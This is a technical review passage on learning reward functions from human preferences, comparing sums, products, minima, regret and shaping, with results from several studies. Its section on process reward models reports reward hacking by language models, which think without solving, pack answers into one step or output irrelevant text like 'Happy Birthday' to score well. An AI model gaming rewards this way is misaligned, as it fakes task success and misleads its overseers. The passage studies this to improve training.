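Multiplying the scores is right when every step has to succeed and each score is the probability that its step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. If the scores describe three jumps across a stream, the first robot gets across 8.1 percent of the time and the second 21.6 percent. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the sum and the product as two cases of a general rule for combining step rewards, and prove that when every step must succeed, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

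The minimum suits tasks in which the weakest part limits the whole. For example, the narrowest section of a pipe limits the flow, and a second section just as narrow makes little further difference. The minimum and the product can rank sequences differently. Scores of 0.5, 1 and 1 have a lower minimum than 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, but a higher product (0.5 against 0.216). For a mathematical proof, the product is better if the scores are probabilities that each step is correct given the earlier ones, while the minimum is better if they measure how serious the flaw in each step is and only the worst flaw matters.

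These rules are closer to a sum than they look. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a reward model that learns its own step scores can rank individual sequences by their products while still adding the scores. But averaging logarithms, like averaging squared returns, can rank policies wrongly. A policy that achieves a product of 0.5 half of the time and 0.01 the other half succeeds more often than one that always achieves 0.216, yet its average logarithm is lower, −2.65 against −1.53.

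Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula with a multiplier avoids this error. If we subtract 1 from the product, so that an empty sequence is worth 0, a step with success probability p gets a reward of p − 1 and a multiplier of p. We can then value the sequence 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 by working backward. The last step is worth −0.4, the last two are worth −0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.64, and all three are worth −0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.64) = −0.784, which equals the product, 0.216, minus 1. The product is therefore memoryless but not additive.

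The minimum isn't even memoryless. A continuation with a score of 0.9 is better than one with 0.6, but after a step with a score of 0.1 they are equally good, because the minimum is 0.1 either way. The minimum can be written as a sum only if the state records the lowest score so far. The reward for the first step is then its own score, and the reward for each later step is the change in the minimum. For the sequence 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, the rewards are 0.9, 0 and −0.8, which add up to 0.1.

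### When the past changes what a step is worth

Designers can add a room's status or a running minimum to the state because they know it matters. With human feedback, they often don't know which parts of the past influenced the rater. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) train a reward model to find this out in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. In one of their tasks, entering a treasure zone is worth something only if the agent has already picked up a key. In another, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The state contains only the agent's position, so the same step into the treasure zone can deserve different rewards.

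Their approach borrows from multiple instance learning, in which a learner is given a label for a bag of items and must infer each item's label. Here the bag is a trajectory, its label is the return, and the items are the steps. The model processes the steps in order with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory forward, and predicts each reward from the memory and usually also the current step. It adds up these rewards, and training reduces the squared difference between the total and the label.

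The agent also needs the model's memory. An agent that sees only its position can't tell whether it has the key, so it can't learn when to look for it, even if every reward is correct. Early and colleagues therefore add the memory to the agent's state. Agents trained this way matched, and sometimes outperformed, agents that had access to the true hidden information and rewards. However, the labels were exact returns produced by a program, not preferences between clips.

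Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real comparisons, which they made themselves as people familiar with the tasks. Their model changes the usual sum in two ways:

score of a segment = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The reward r at each step depends on all the steps up to that point, and the weight w depends on the whole segment, so the model can give more weight to decisive moments. The weights add up to 1. Kim and colleagues compared this model with the usual sum and with an LSTM whose rewards depend on the past but have equal weight. In each case, the same algorithm then trained an agent on stored data. The results are averages over eight runs, and the first column shows agents trained on the benchmark's own reward:

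| Tasks | Benchmark reward | Usual sum | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation (score) | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion (score) | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot manipulation (success, %) | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The advantage is large in the mazes and small in manipulation, where the LSTM did worse than the usual sum, so letting rewards depend on the past doesn't always help. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from modelling human judgement better. The Preference Transformer performed well even when a program labelled the segments by adding up the benchmark's rewards, where the usual sum is exactly right. Kim and colleagues suspect that using the history helps it learn rewards that are easier to train on.

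Stronger evidence for including history comes from a task that requires it. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do two backflips in one jump. The reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed, which its current pose doesn't show. The model without history failed to learn the trick.

The human labels also often differed from the program's. In one maze example, the person took into account which way the robot was heading, and the program didn't. People could still be adding up step rewards, because someone who prefers a robot heading towards the goal may be counting rewards it will earn after the clip ends. The disagreement therefore shows that people don't rank clips by the benchmark's partial return, but it doesn't show how they do rank them.

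### When people don't add

Psychologists have found cases in which people's overall judgement of an experience isn't a sum. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people completed two trials with painfully cold water. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose gradually to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less painful. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, about seven in ten chose the long one.

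The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, so any sum that counts pain as negative ranks it lower. Suppose ten seconds at 14 °C count as −8 and ten seconds of the milder ending as −6. The short trial then totals −48 and the long one −66. The choice fits the *peak–end rule*, under which people judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final one, with little regard for its duration. By this rule, the short trial scores −8 and the long one −7.

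A reward model that adds up step rewards can fit this preference only by giving the last 30 seconds of the long trial a positive reward, even though they were mildly painful. Both trials start with the same minute, which cancels out when the model compares their totals. An agent trained on this model would seek out mild pain and prolong it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to reward modelling. The participants remembered something they had felt, while a rater usually watches two short clips and can compare them directly. Early and colleagues mention the peak–end rule as one possible reason earlier events might affect a rater's judgement of later ones, but also note that such effects can reflect sensible preferences. A good ending may really matter more, as when a robot delivers a full cup after a clumsy start.

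The difference affects how to use a model like the Preference Transformer, whose weights help explain the rater's choices during training. Kim and colleagues then leave the weights out and give the agent only the rewards. This is reasonable if the weights describe what catches a rater's attention, because the agent shouldn't inherit a quirk of the rater's memory. If they describe what matters about the sequence, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Comparisons alone can't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same choices.

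### Adding up scores for correctness

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tests the sum in practice on language models that solve mathematical problems. The models were trained with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution for correctness. When researchers use these scores to choose the best of several finished solutions, they typically compare the lowest score in each. Reinforcement learning usually adds the scores up instead, so training optimizes a different quantity from the one used for selection.

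PURE also uses the minimum step score in training. Every step through the worst one gets the minimum as its return, because the earlier steps led to the mistake. Later steps get 0, because they can't change the minimum. For the scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the usual method of summing the scores from each step onward gives returns of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9, while PURE gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.

To implement this without rewriting the training program, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores:

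new score of step i = score of step i × exp(−score of step i / T) / Σⱼ exp(−score of step j / T)

When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. PURE uses T = 0.1, which turns the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 into about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999. Despite the paper's title, PURE still sums these new scores, but each one now depends on the whole solution.

In one training example, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and six steps of an incorrect solution. Under the original sum, the thinking steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all the solution steps had negative returns. Training on these returns makes the model more likely to think and less likely to solve the problem. Under PURE, all nine returns were negative, and the first incorrect step had the lowest.

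With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 when the model was trained only on *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check of the final answer. On one benchmark, the models trained with process scores reached the same accuracy as the model without them in about 30 percent as many training steps.

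Combining process scores for all problems with answer checks for a tenth of them worked best, averaging 53.3 across five benchmarks. But nearly all of this lead comes from AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5 percent, while process scores alone and verifiable rewards alone each scored 60 percent. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0, process scores alone 45.4, and verifiable rewards alone 45.3. The combination also led by two to four points with two other base models, so it probably does help, though by less than its lead in the five-benchmark average.

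Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task:

- The model only thinks and never solves the problem. They attribute this to the sum, which favours steps that reliably score well.
- The model puts its whole solution into a single, very long step. This happened when they compared each step with the average step score of other responses, which penalised responses with more steps.
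- The model writes nothing, or something irrelevant such as "Happy Birthday." The process reward model reads from left to right and scores a step without knowing that nothing will follow it.

Only the first problem is caused by adding step rewards. The third appeared at training step 270 even with the minimum, when the model had only process scores to learn from. The answer checks prevented this problem. The reported 49.3 comes from the best version saved during training. Using the minimum may even encourage very short responses, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

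One reply to the paper is that these scores were never meant to be added up as rewards. The process reward model judges whether a step is correct. Nothing in its training implies that ten correct steps are worth twice as much as five, or that three correct remarks make up for a wrong answer. Summing the scores favors padding because every correct step raises the total, including steps that contribute nothing to the solution. On this view, the collapse comes from misusing the scores and doesn't weaken the case for ranking by return.

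The reply is largely right. The runs with verifiable rewards also maximised a return, with a single reward at the end, and they trained well. Training a reward model by comparing totals would also push its reward for padding towards zero, provided that raters saw padded solutions and disliked them. But the reply also implies that adding up a sensible measure of step quality won't necessarily measure the quality of the sequence.

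Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't solve the problem either. Correct steps then earn about 0 and mistakes lose points, so padding no longer raises the total, which falls from 2.54 to −6.46 in the nine-step example. But an empty response now scores 0, which is more than an attempt with a mistake in it gets.

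## Ranking excerpts and sequences of different lengths

The argument for ranking by return applies to complete trajectories. But raters often see only excerpts, and the usual method treats each excerpt as if it were the whole task.

For the robot with the cup, the careful trajectory A has the higher return. But over the first two steps the partial returns are −1 for A and 2 for B, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 95 percent of raters will prefer B. A rater who sees that half the water is on the floor will probably prefer A. The partial return leaves out the states in which an excerpt begins and ends.

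### What the partial return leaves out

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give two cases of this. In the first, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. One excerpt shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the formula predicts an even split, even though the first excerpt contains only optimal moves and the second only bad ones.

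In the second case, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the excerpt ends just before the crash. Another car is about to crash when its excerpt begins, but escapes with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because it hasn't hit anything yet and the scrape lowers the other car's return.

Knox and colleagues propose ranking excerpts by *regret* instead, which is how much return the decisions in an excerpt give up compared with optimal decisions. Under the optimal policy, the best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed:

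regret = −Σ Adv\*(s, a) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the excerpt, and the asterisk again means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the negated regret as the score, so the excerpt with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

The formula becomes simpler when chance plays no part. Each action then leads to one known state, and its Q-value is the step reward plus the value of that next state. For an excerpt that passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ and earns r₁ and r₂,

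regret = [V\*(s₀) − r₁ − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − r₂ − V\*(s₂)] = V\*(s₀) − [r₁ + r₂ + V\*(s₂)]

The value of the middle state cancels, as do all the intermediate values in a longer excerpt. This leaves the best return possible at the start minus the best return still possible after the moves in the excerpt.

Suppose the agent on the grid starts five moves from the goal, in a state worth −5. After two moves towards the goal, it is three moves away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two moves in the wrong direction, it is seven moves away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. In the car example, suppose a car loses 100 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape. The first car starts in a state worth 0, earns 0 and ends in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts in a state worth −5, because a scrape is the best outcome still possible. It loses 5 points and ends in a state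 worth 0, so its regret is 0.

Regret and return give the same ranking if both sequences start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. The final states are worth 0 and the starting values are equal, so the sequences differ in regret by exactly as much as they differ in return. The starting state matters because a robot that starts 20 moves from the goal has a lower return than one that starts five moves away, even if both drive perfectly.

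*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for language models. The sum of rewards for an unfinished piece of reasoning counts only the steps so far, while people judge the reasoning by where it will probably lead.

### Good decisions and good luck

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one with a reward of 11 or −10, each equally likely. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the higher reward is 9 instead of 11, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average and the safe one is better. But in both cases, a rater who compares outcomes without error ranks winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last. Nobody could tell which action is better from these comparisons, even with infinitely many of them. Knox and colleagues use this example to prove that ranking by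 partial return doesn't always determine the optimal policy.

A rater who judges by regret gives different answers in the two cases. With a prize of 11, the gamble has a regret of 0 whether the agent wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, the gamble has a regret of 0.5 and the safe action has a regret of 0. These results require the general definition of regret. The simplified formula includes the actual outcome, so with a prize of 11 it gives a winner a regret of −10.5 and a loser a regret of 10.5 for the same decision.

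Raters' mistakes can provide the missing information, because under the Bradley–Terry formula they become rarer as the gap between two scores grows. If we divide the payments by 10 before putting them into the formula, raters choose the safe payment over the loss 73.1 percent of the time. They choose the win over the safe payment 75.0 percent of the time if the prize is 11, and 71.1 percent if it is 9. The gamble is worth taking when the win beats the safe payment more often than the safe payment beats the loss.

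However, reliably distinguishing 75.0 from 73.1 percent would take about 4,000 comparisons of each pair, and the method fails if raters' mistakes don't follow the formula. With the payments at full size, mistakes would be too rare to help, because raters would choose the safe payment over a win of 11 only about once in 60,000 comparisons.

Knox and colleagues tested this on small grids where some squares gave one of two rewards at random. A program generated 3,000 labels per task using either partial return or regret, and the reward model used the same criterion as its labels. When the two possible rewards were 1,000 and −50, learning from regret produced a near-optimal policy in all ten tasks, while learning from partial returns did so in none, with or without noise in the labels. When the rewards were 100 and −1,000, learning from partial returns failed in all ten tasks with noise-free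 labels but succeeded in all ten with noisy labels.

Excerpts that are too short can cause the same problem even without chance events. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly, in one step that loses 10 points, or by a detour of two steps that lose 4 points each. The detour is better because it loses only 8 points in total. If each detour step lost 6 points instead, the total would be 12 and the direct exit would be better. Noiseless comparisons of single steps give the same results in both cases, because each detour step loses fewer points than the direct exit.

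In simulations with noiseless labels, Knox and colleagues found that learning from partial returns improved markedly as excerpts grew from 1 step to 20. At 20 steps, it did about as well as learning from regret.

### Adding a constant to every step

Researchers usually compare excerpts of equal length, so they cannot tell from the comparisons whether a constant has been added to every step reward. Adding a constant c raises the partial return of any excerpt with L steps by cL. The difference between two excerpts of the same length stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. This is one of several ways in which different step rewards can fit the same comparisons.

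Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless in tasks of fixed length, because it changes every return by the same amount. But it can reverse the agent's objective when the agent's actions determine how long the task lasts. On the grid, a reward of −1 per move makes the agent hurry to the goal. If we add 2, each move earns +1, and the agent does best by never arriving. Regret doesn't have this ambiguity, because a constant that changes which moves are optimal also changes their regret.

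To partly remedy the problem with partial returns, Knox and colleagues suggest including excerpts that continue after the task has ended and fixing the reward for those extra steps at 0. With a reward of −1 per move, an agent that reaches the goal on its first move then earns (−1, 0, 0), while one that is still travelling earns (−1, −1, −1). If the reward model learned +1 per move instead, the rewards would be (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and it would predict the wrong preference. The comparison therefore helps determine the constant added to the reward for each move.

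This remedy assumes that people place no value on the time after the task, which may not be true if a robot that finishes early can start on other work. The common alternatives also involve an assumption. For example, Christiano and colleagues fixed the constant by convention when they shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero. In a task where every move is penalized, this shift gives the least penalized moves a positive reward, and an agent that can postpone the end may then collect those rewards indefinitely.

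Comparing sequences of different lengths also helps determine the constant, because it adds more to the longer one. But the sum then depends on length, which may be irrelevant to what the rater is judging. Dividing by the number of steps removes this effect and introduces other errors:

| Sequences compared | Sums | Means | Which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal in 3 moves or in 6, at −1 per move | −3 and −6 | −1 and −1 | The sum, because the first is faster |
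| Crashing, at −10, after 4 uneventful steps or after 99 | −10 and −10 | −2 and −0.1 | The sum, because uneventful steps don't make up for a crash |
| Excerpts of 50 and 100 steps from the same steady walk, at +1 per step | 50 and 100 | 1 and 1 | The mean, because the walking is equally good |

The mean also penalises useful steps that are worth less than the average. If an assistant's first reply earns 5 and its second earns 3, the second raises the total to 8 but lowers the mean to 4. Adding a constant c to every step's reward raises every mean by c, so comparing means can't determine c even when the sequences differ in length.

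The sum is the right choice for complete trajectories if the aim is the greatest total reward. The mean suits tasks with no natural end, such as running a conveyor belt, where the aim is the most reward per step. Neither is reliable for excerpts of unequal length. Regret ranks the two excerpts of the steady walk equally if the walking is optimal, since both have a regret of 0. But if every step is slightly wrong, the longer excerpt has twice the regret of the shorter, even though the walking is equally good. The simplest solution is to cut the excerpts to the same length and include some that run past the end of the task.

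### How people judged a delivery van

To find out which criterion people use, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost 1 dollar, or 2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that cost 1. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move excerpts. Since the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every excerpt.

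The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants for doing badly on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. Regret predicted these better than partial return did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 56 and 54 percent for the answer a person gave, so neither criterion predicted individual answers well. The researchers chose many of the pairs because the two criteria disagreed on them, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

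They then fitted the weight people gave to each part of the simplified regret formula. If the partial return has a weight of 1, regret gives the end state a weight of 1 and the start state −1, while ranking by partial return gives both 0. The best fit was 0.94 for the end state and −0.53 for the start state, with a loss of 0.55. People therefore weighted the end state almost as heavily as regret does, but the start state only about half as heavily.

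Both criteria led to near-optimal policies when the training sets contained about 180 preferences or more. With about 18 to 90 preferences, regret did so more often. However, this comparison included extra preferences that the researchers had collected specifically to help partial return, some of them for excerpts that continued after the end of the task. After the first round of 1,437 preferences, the policy learned with partial return had scored −12.7 and the one learned with regret had scored 0.999, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. Without the excerpts that continued after the end of the task, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. The undetermined constant therefore caused the worst failure, and researchers can largely correct for it without switching to regret.

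### Why the usual method often works anyway

Reward models based on partial return work surprisingly well if people judge excerpts by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people's choices depend on sums of optimal advantages, the step scores such a model learns are estimates of those advantages, even though researchers call them rewards.

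This mistake is harmless if the estimates are exact. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0 and all others have negative rewards, so an agent gets the highest possible total by always choosing a best action. Later rewards aren't counted twice, because an advantage subtracts the value of the state. Advantages may even be easier to learn from than the true rewards, since an agent can identify the best action from the immediate advantages alone. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages.

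Errors in the estimates can do more damage. If the best actions have estimates slightly above 0, an agent may find a loop that returns it to the same state with a small positive total reward, and repeat it forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a small negative total, the agent will try to end the task even when it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the estimates as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest estimate. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the loop with the highest total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better. Including steps after the end of the task moved the best estimates closer to 0, but not all the way.

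The same paper reinterprets the usual training of chatbots, which treats each reply as a complete task. That training ignores the later turns of a conversation if the scores are rewards. But if the scores are estimates of optimal advantages, they already account for the later turns, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, provided that raters considered where each reply would lead.

We can also avoid the mistake by not learning a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream models of preference. It uses Contrastive Preference Learning, which assumes the regret model and fits a policy directly to the comparisons.

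### Steering people towards one criterion

Researchers can try to make people judge excerpts the way the reward model assumes, instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In one experiment, they displayed each excerpt's partial return or regret next to it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities, and in a variant, people then judged excerpts from an unfamiliar spaceship game. In a third, they changed only the question they asked.

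For each criterion, the table shows the percentage of preferences that were for the better-scoring excerpt. The control groups received no steering.

| Method | Partial return, control | Partial return, steered | Regret, control | Regret, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
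| Changing the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Regret predicted the preferences better than partial return in every control group. This supports the earlier study, although the groups outside the first experiment had only nine or ten people each. Showing people the numbers worked for both criteria, but it requires knowing the true rewards, so there would be no need to learn them. Training also worked for both when people stayed with the same game, but training in regret had no effect in the new game. The people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate there than those trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them.

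The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not change them significantly, perhaps because people were already judging the paths that way.

More consistent answers didn't always produce better rewards. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal policies less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial returns leave out. People trained in partial return also agreed with their rule less than people trained in regret agreed with theirs, with average ratings of 4.2 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

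Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a poor decision could turn out well. One question was meant to make people judge the decision, and another to make them count the lucky or unlucky result. Neither significantly moved answers towards its intended criterion, and the question about the result moved them towards regret instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that collecting both kinds of judgement may be useful. For example, people can prefer winning a lottery to losing it when they compare outcomes, and still judge that buying the ticket was a mistake when they compare decisions.

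### Objections to regret

Ranking by regret assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour. That is plausible for a van near a sheep, but much less so for a chess opening or a step in an unfamiliar proof. Knox and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this, and they designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were often hard to find. Regret still predicted people's choices better, so it can be useful even when the assumption is only partly true. However, all the participants had learned the rules and rewards beforehand.

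*SP3O* objects that regret requires too much knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Its own criterion lies between partial return and regret and takes into account the value of the last state and action. Marklund and Van Roy make a related proposal in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), in which the score of an excerpt is its *bootstrapped return*:

score = partial return + the value that the rater expects from the final state

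Marklund and Van Roy show that one can infer what the rater wants separately from what the rater expects to happen, even if those expectations are wrong. The two are easy to confuse, since someone who prefers an excerpt that ends near a bridge may like bridges or may expect the bridge to lead to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score to model how people choose between excerpts.

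The bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so it can still penalise an excerpt for starting in a bad position. Knox and colleagues tested a similar score on their human data, using the true optimal values as the expectations. The policies learned with regret were at least as good as those learned with this score for every amount of data.

A different problem arises when the agent can't act optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road has no regret for a perfect driver, but if a rater prefers it for that reason and the trained car steers imprecisely, the car may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the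 rater expects the agent to follow after training.

An experiment on a grid with cliffs tested the effect of wrong expectations. The agents made random moves at a fixed rate, and a program labelled excerpts according to an assumed rate. For agents that never moved at random, labels based on the correct rate led to an average return of 7.92, while labels that assumed 50 percent random moves led to 3.47. For agents that moved at random half the time, the correct assumption led to −7.36 and the assumption of perfect play led to −8.45. But the correct assumption wasn't always best. When agents moved at random 10 percent of the time, labels that assumed perfect play led to 3.11, while labels that assumed the true rate led to only 1.47.

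People's expectations about an agent affect their preferences. In a study of simulated driving, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of the car driving well and others a video of it crashing. All participants then chose between faster and more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the agent can currently do.

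Regret is also harder to compute. The optimal values depend on the rewards, so the program has to estimate them again each time training changes the rewards. Knox and colleagues made this manageable by preparing a collection of policies in advance and using the best of them as an approximation. Their reward function had only six adjustable numbers, and they describe scaling the method up as an open problem.

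*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters that compare complete trajectories by total reward instead of comparing excerpts, because labels based on the partial returns of excerpts don't match human judgements. But each label then covers many more steps, which makes it harder to tell which steps were responsible for the result.

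## What a ranking of totals reveals about single steps

A rater compares two sequences and gives one answer, which training uses to adjust the score of every step. The loss function from the first section determines how much each score changes.

### How a comparison changes the step scores

Suppose the rater prefers A to B. The loss is then −log P, where P = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)) is the probability that the model gave to this answer. The derivative of log sigmoid(z) is 1 − sigmoid(z), so

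∂loss / ∂R(A) = −(1 − P)

∂loss / ∂R(B) = 1 − P

Raising any step score in A raises R(A) by the same amount, so the loss has the same derivative, −(1 − P), with respect to every step score in A. For every step score in B, the derivative is 1 − P. Training to lower the loss therefore pushes every step score in A up and every step score in B down with equal strength, in proportion to 1 − P. If a step occurs in both sequences, the two pushes cancel.

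Suppose a rater cares only about how much water is left in the robot's cup. The robot first detours around the chair or squeezes past it, then sets down a full cup or a half-empty one. All four scores start at 0, and each update adds the whole push. A tie counts as a label of one half, so the push on the first sequence is 0.5 − P.

| Comparison | Detour | Squeeze | Full cup | Half-empty cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
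| Detour and full cup beats squeeze and half-empty cup | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Detour and full cup beats detour and half-empty cup | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| Detour and half-empty cup ties with squeeze and half-empty cup | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.77 | −0.77 |

The first comparison gives the detour as much credit as the full cup, although the route doesn't matter to this rater. The second has the detour on both sides, so only the scores for the cup change. The third removes about half of the detour's credit. Separating the steps takes more than one comparison, with the steps occurring in different combinations.

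*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), and the usual condition for the best fit in logistic regression applies. If each kind of step has its own score, training settles when the following sum is zero for each of them:

Σ (y − P) × (occurrences in the first sequence − occurrences in the second)

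The sum runs over all comparisons, and y is the label. A step gets a high score if it appears on the preferred side more often than the other scores would predict. In practice, a network's weights affect the scores of many steps, so the scores of similar steps also change together.

### Three totals and four unknown scores

Suppose there are two possible first steps, worth a and d, and two possible second steps, worth b and c. We know three of the four totals:

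a + b = 5

a + c = 3

d + b = 4

The fourth total follows from these, although nobody has seen that sequence:

d + c = (d + b) + (a + c) − (a + b) = 4 + 3 − 5 = 2

But the totals don't determine the four scores. They could be a = 1, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 0, or a = 4, b = 1, c = −1 and d = 3. We can add any constant to both first-step scores and subtract it from both second-step scores without changing a total. The first solution gives most of the credit for the best sequence to its second step, b, while the other gives most of it to the first step, a. In both solutions, a is 1 higher than d and b is 2 higher than c, which is all an agent needs to choose well at each step.

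We learn even less from comparisons, because they depend only on differences between totals. The three totals could also be 105, 103 and 104, which would make the fourth 102. And if raters never make mistakes, we learn only the order of the totals. We can still infer that a is better than d, that b is better than c, and that the second difference is larger. But the differences could be 1 and 100 instead of 1 and 2.

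The inference also depends on comparisons that link the sequences. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, their answers don't show how the two pairs relate, unless the pairs share steps. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that a connected set of comparisons determines the rewards up to a scale and a constant when the raters' reliability is also unknown. If some raters may systematically prefer the worse sequence, the sign is uncertain too, because flipping the sign of every reward and every rater's reliability gives the same predictions.

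Good connections between the training and test data aren't enough to make a reward model accurate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four language datasets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. SHP had the best connections to the test data, but the model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate because it learned much larger differences in reward.

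### Ambiguities that leave the best policy unchanged

Moving a constant from one step to the next is a simple case of *potential-based shaping*. Shaping means adding rewards to make a task easier to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number, with 0 for states that end the task:

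new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, the additions over a trajectory of three steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [0 − Φ(s₂)] = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The totals of all trajectories that start there change by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal Φ. For example, the careful robot's steps earned −1, 0 and 4. If its four states have potentials of 0, 2, 3 and 0, each step earns 1 instead. In the example with four unknown scores, the constant is the potential of the states between the first step and the second.

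Shaping lowers the value of a state s, and the Q-value of every action in it, by Φ(s). This leaves the advantages and the best action unchanged. Comparisons can therefore reveal how much better one action is than another even where they can't reveal either action's reward.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any addition of a different form can change the best policy in some environment. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the points on every lap. A potential based on closeness to the goal prevents this when γ = 1, because the agent loses the points it gained when it moves back away from the goal.

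A potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much easier or harder to find. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress from camera images and uses the estimate as the potential. If the estimate keeps rising after the robot drops an object, the extra reward encourages the drop, and the robot needs more experience to learn not to drop it. With good estimates, the robot learns faster. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0 percent with the extra reward, compared with 23.3 percent when the only reward was for finishing the task.

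### What unlimited comparisons would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data. In the table, noisy comparisons are those where the rater's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

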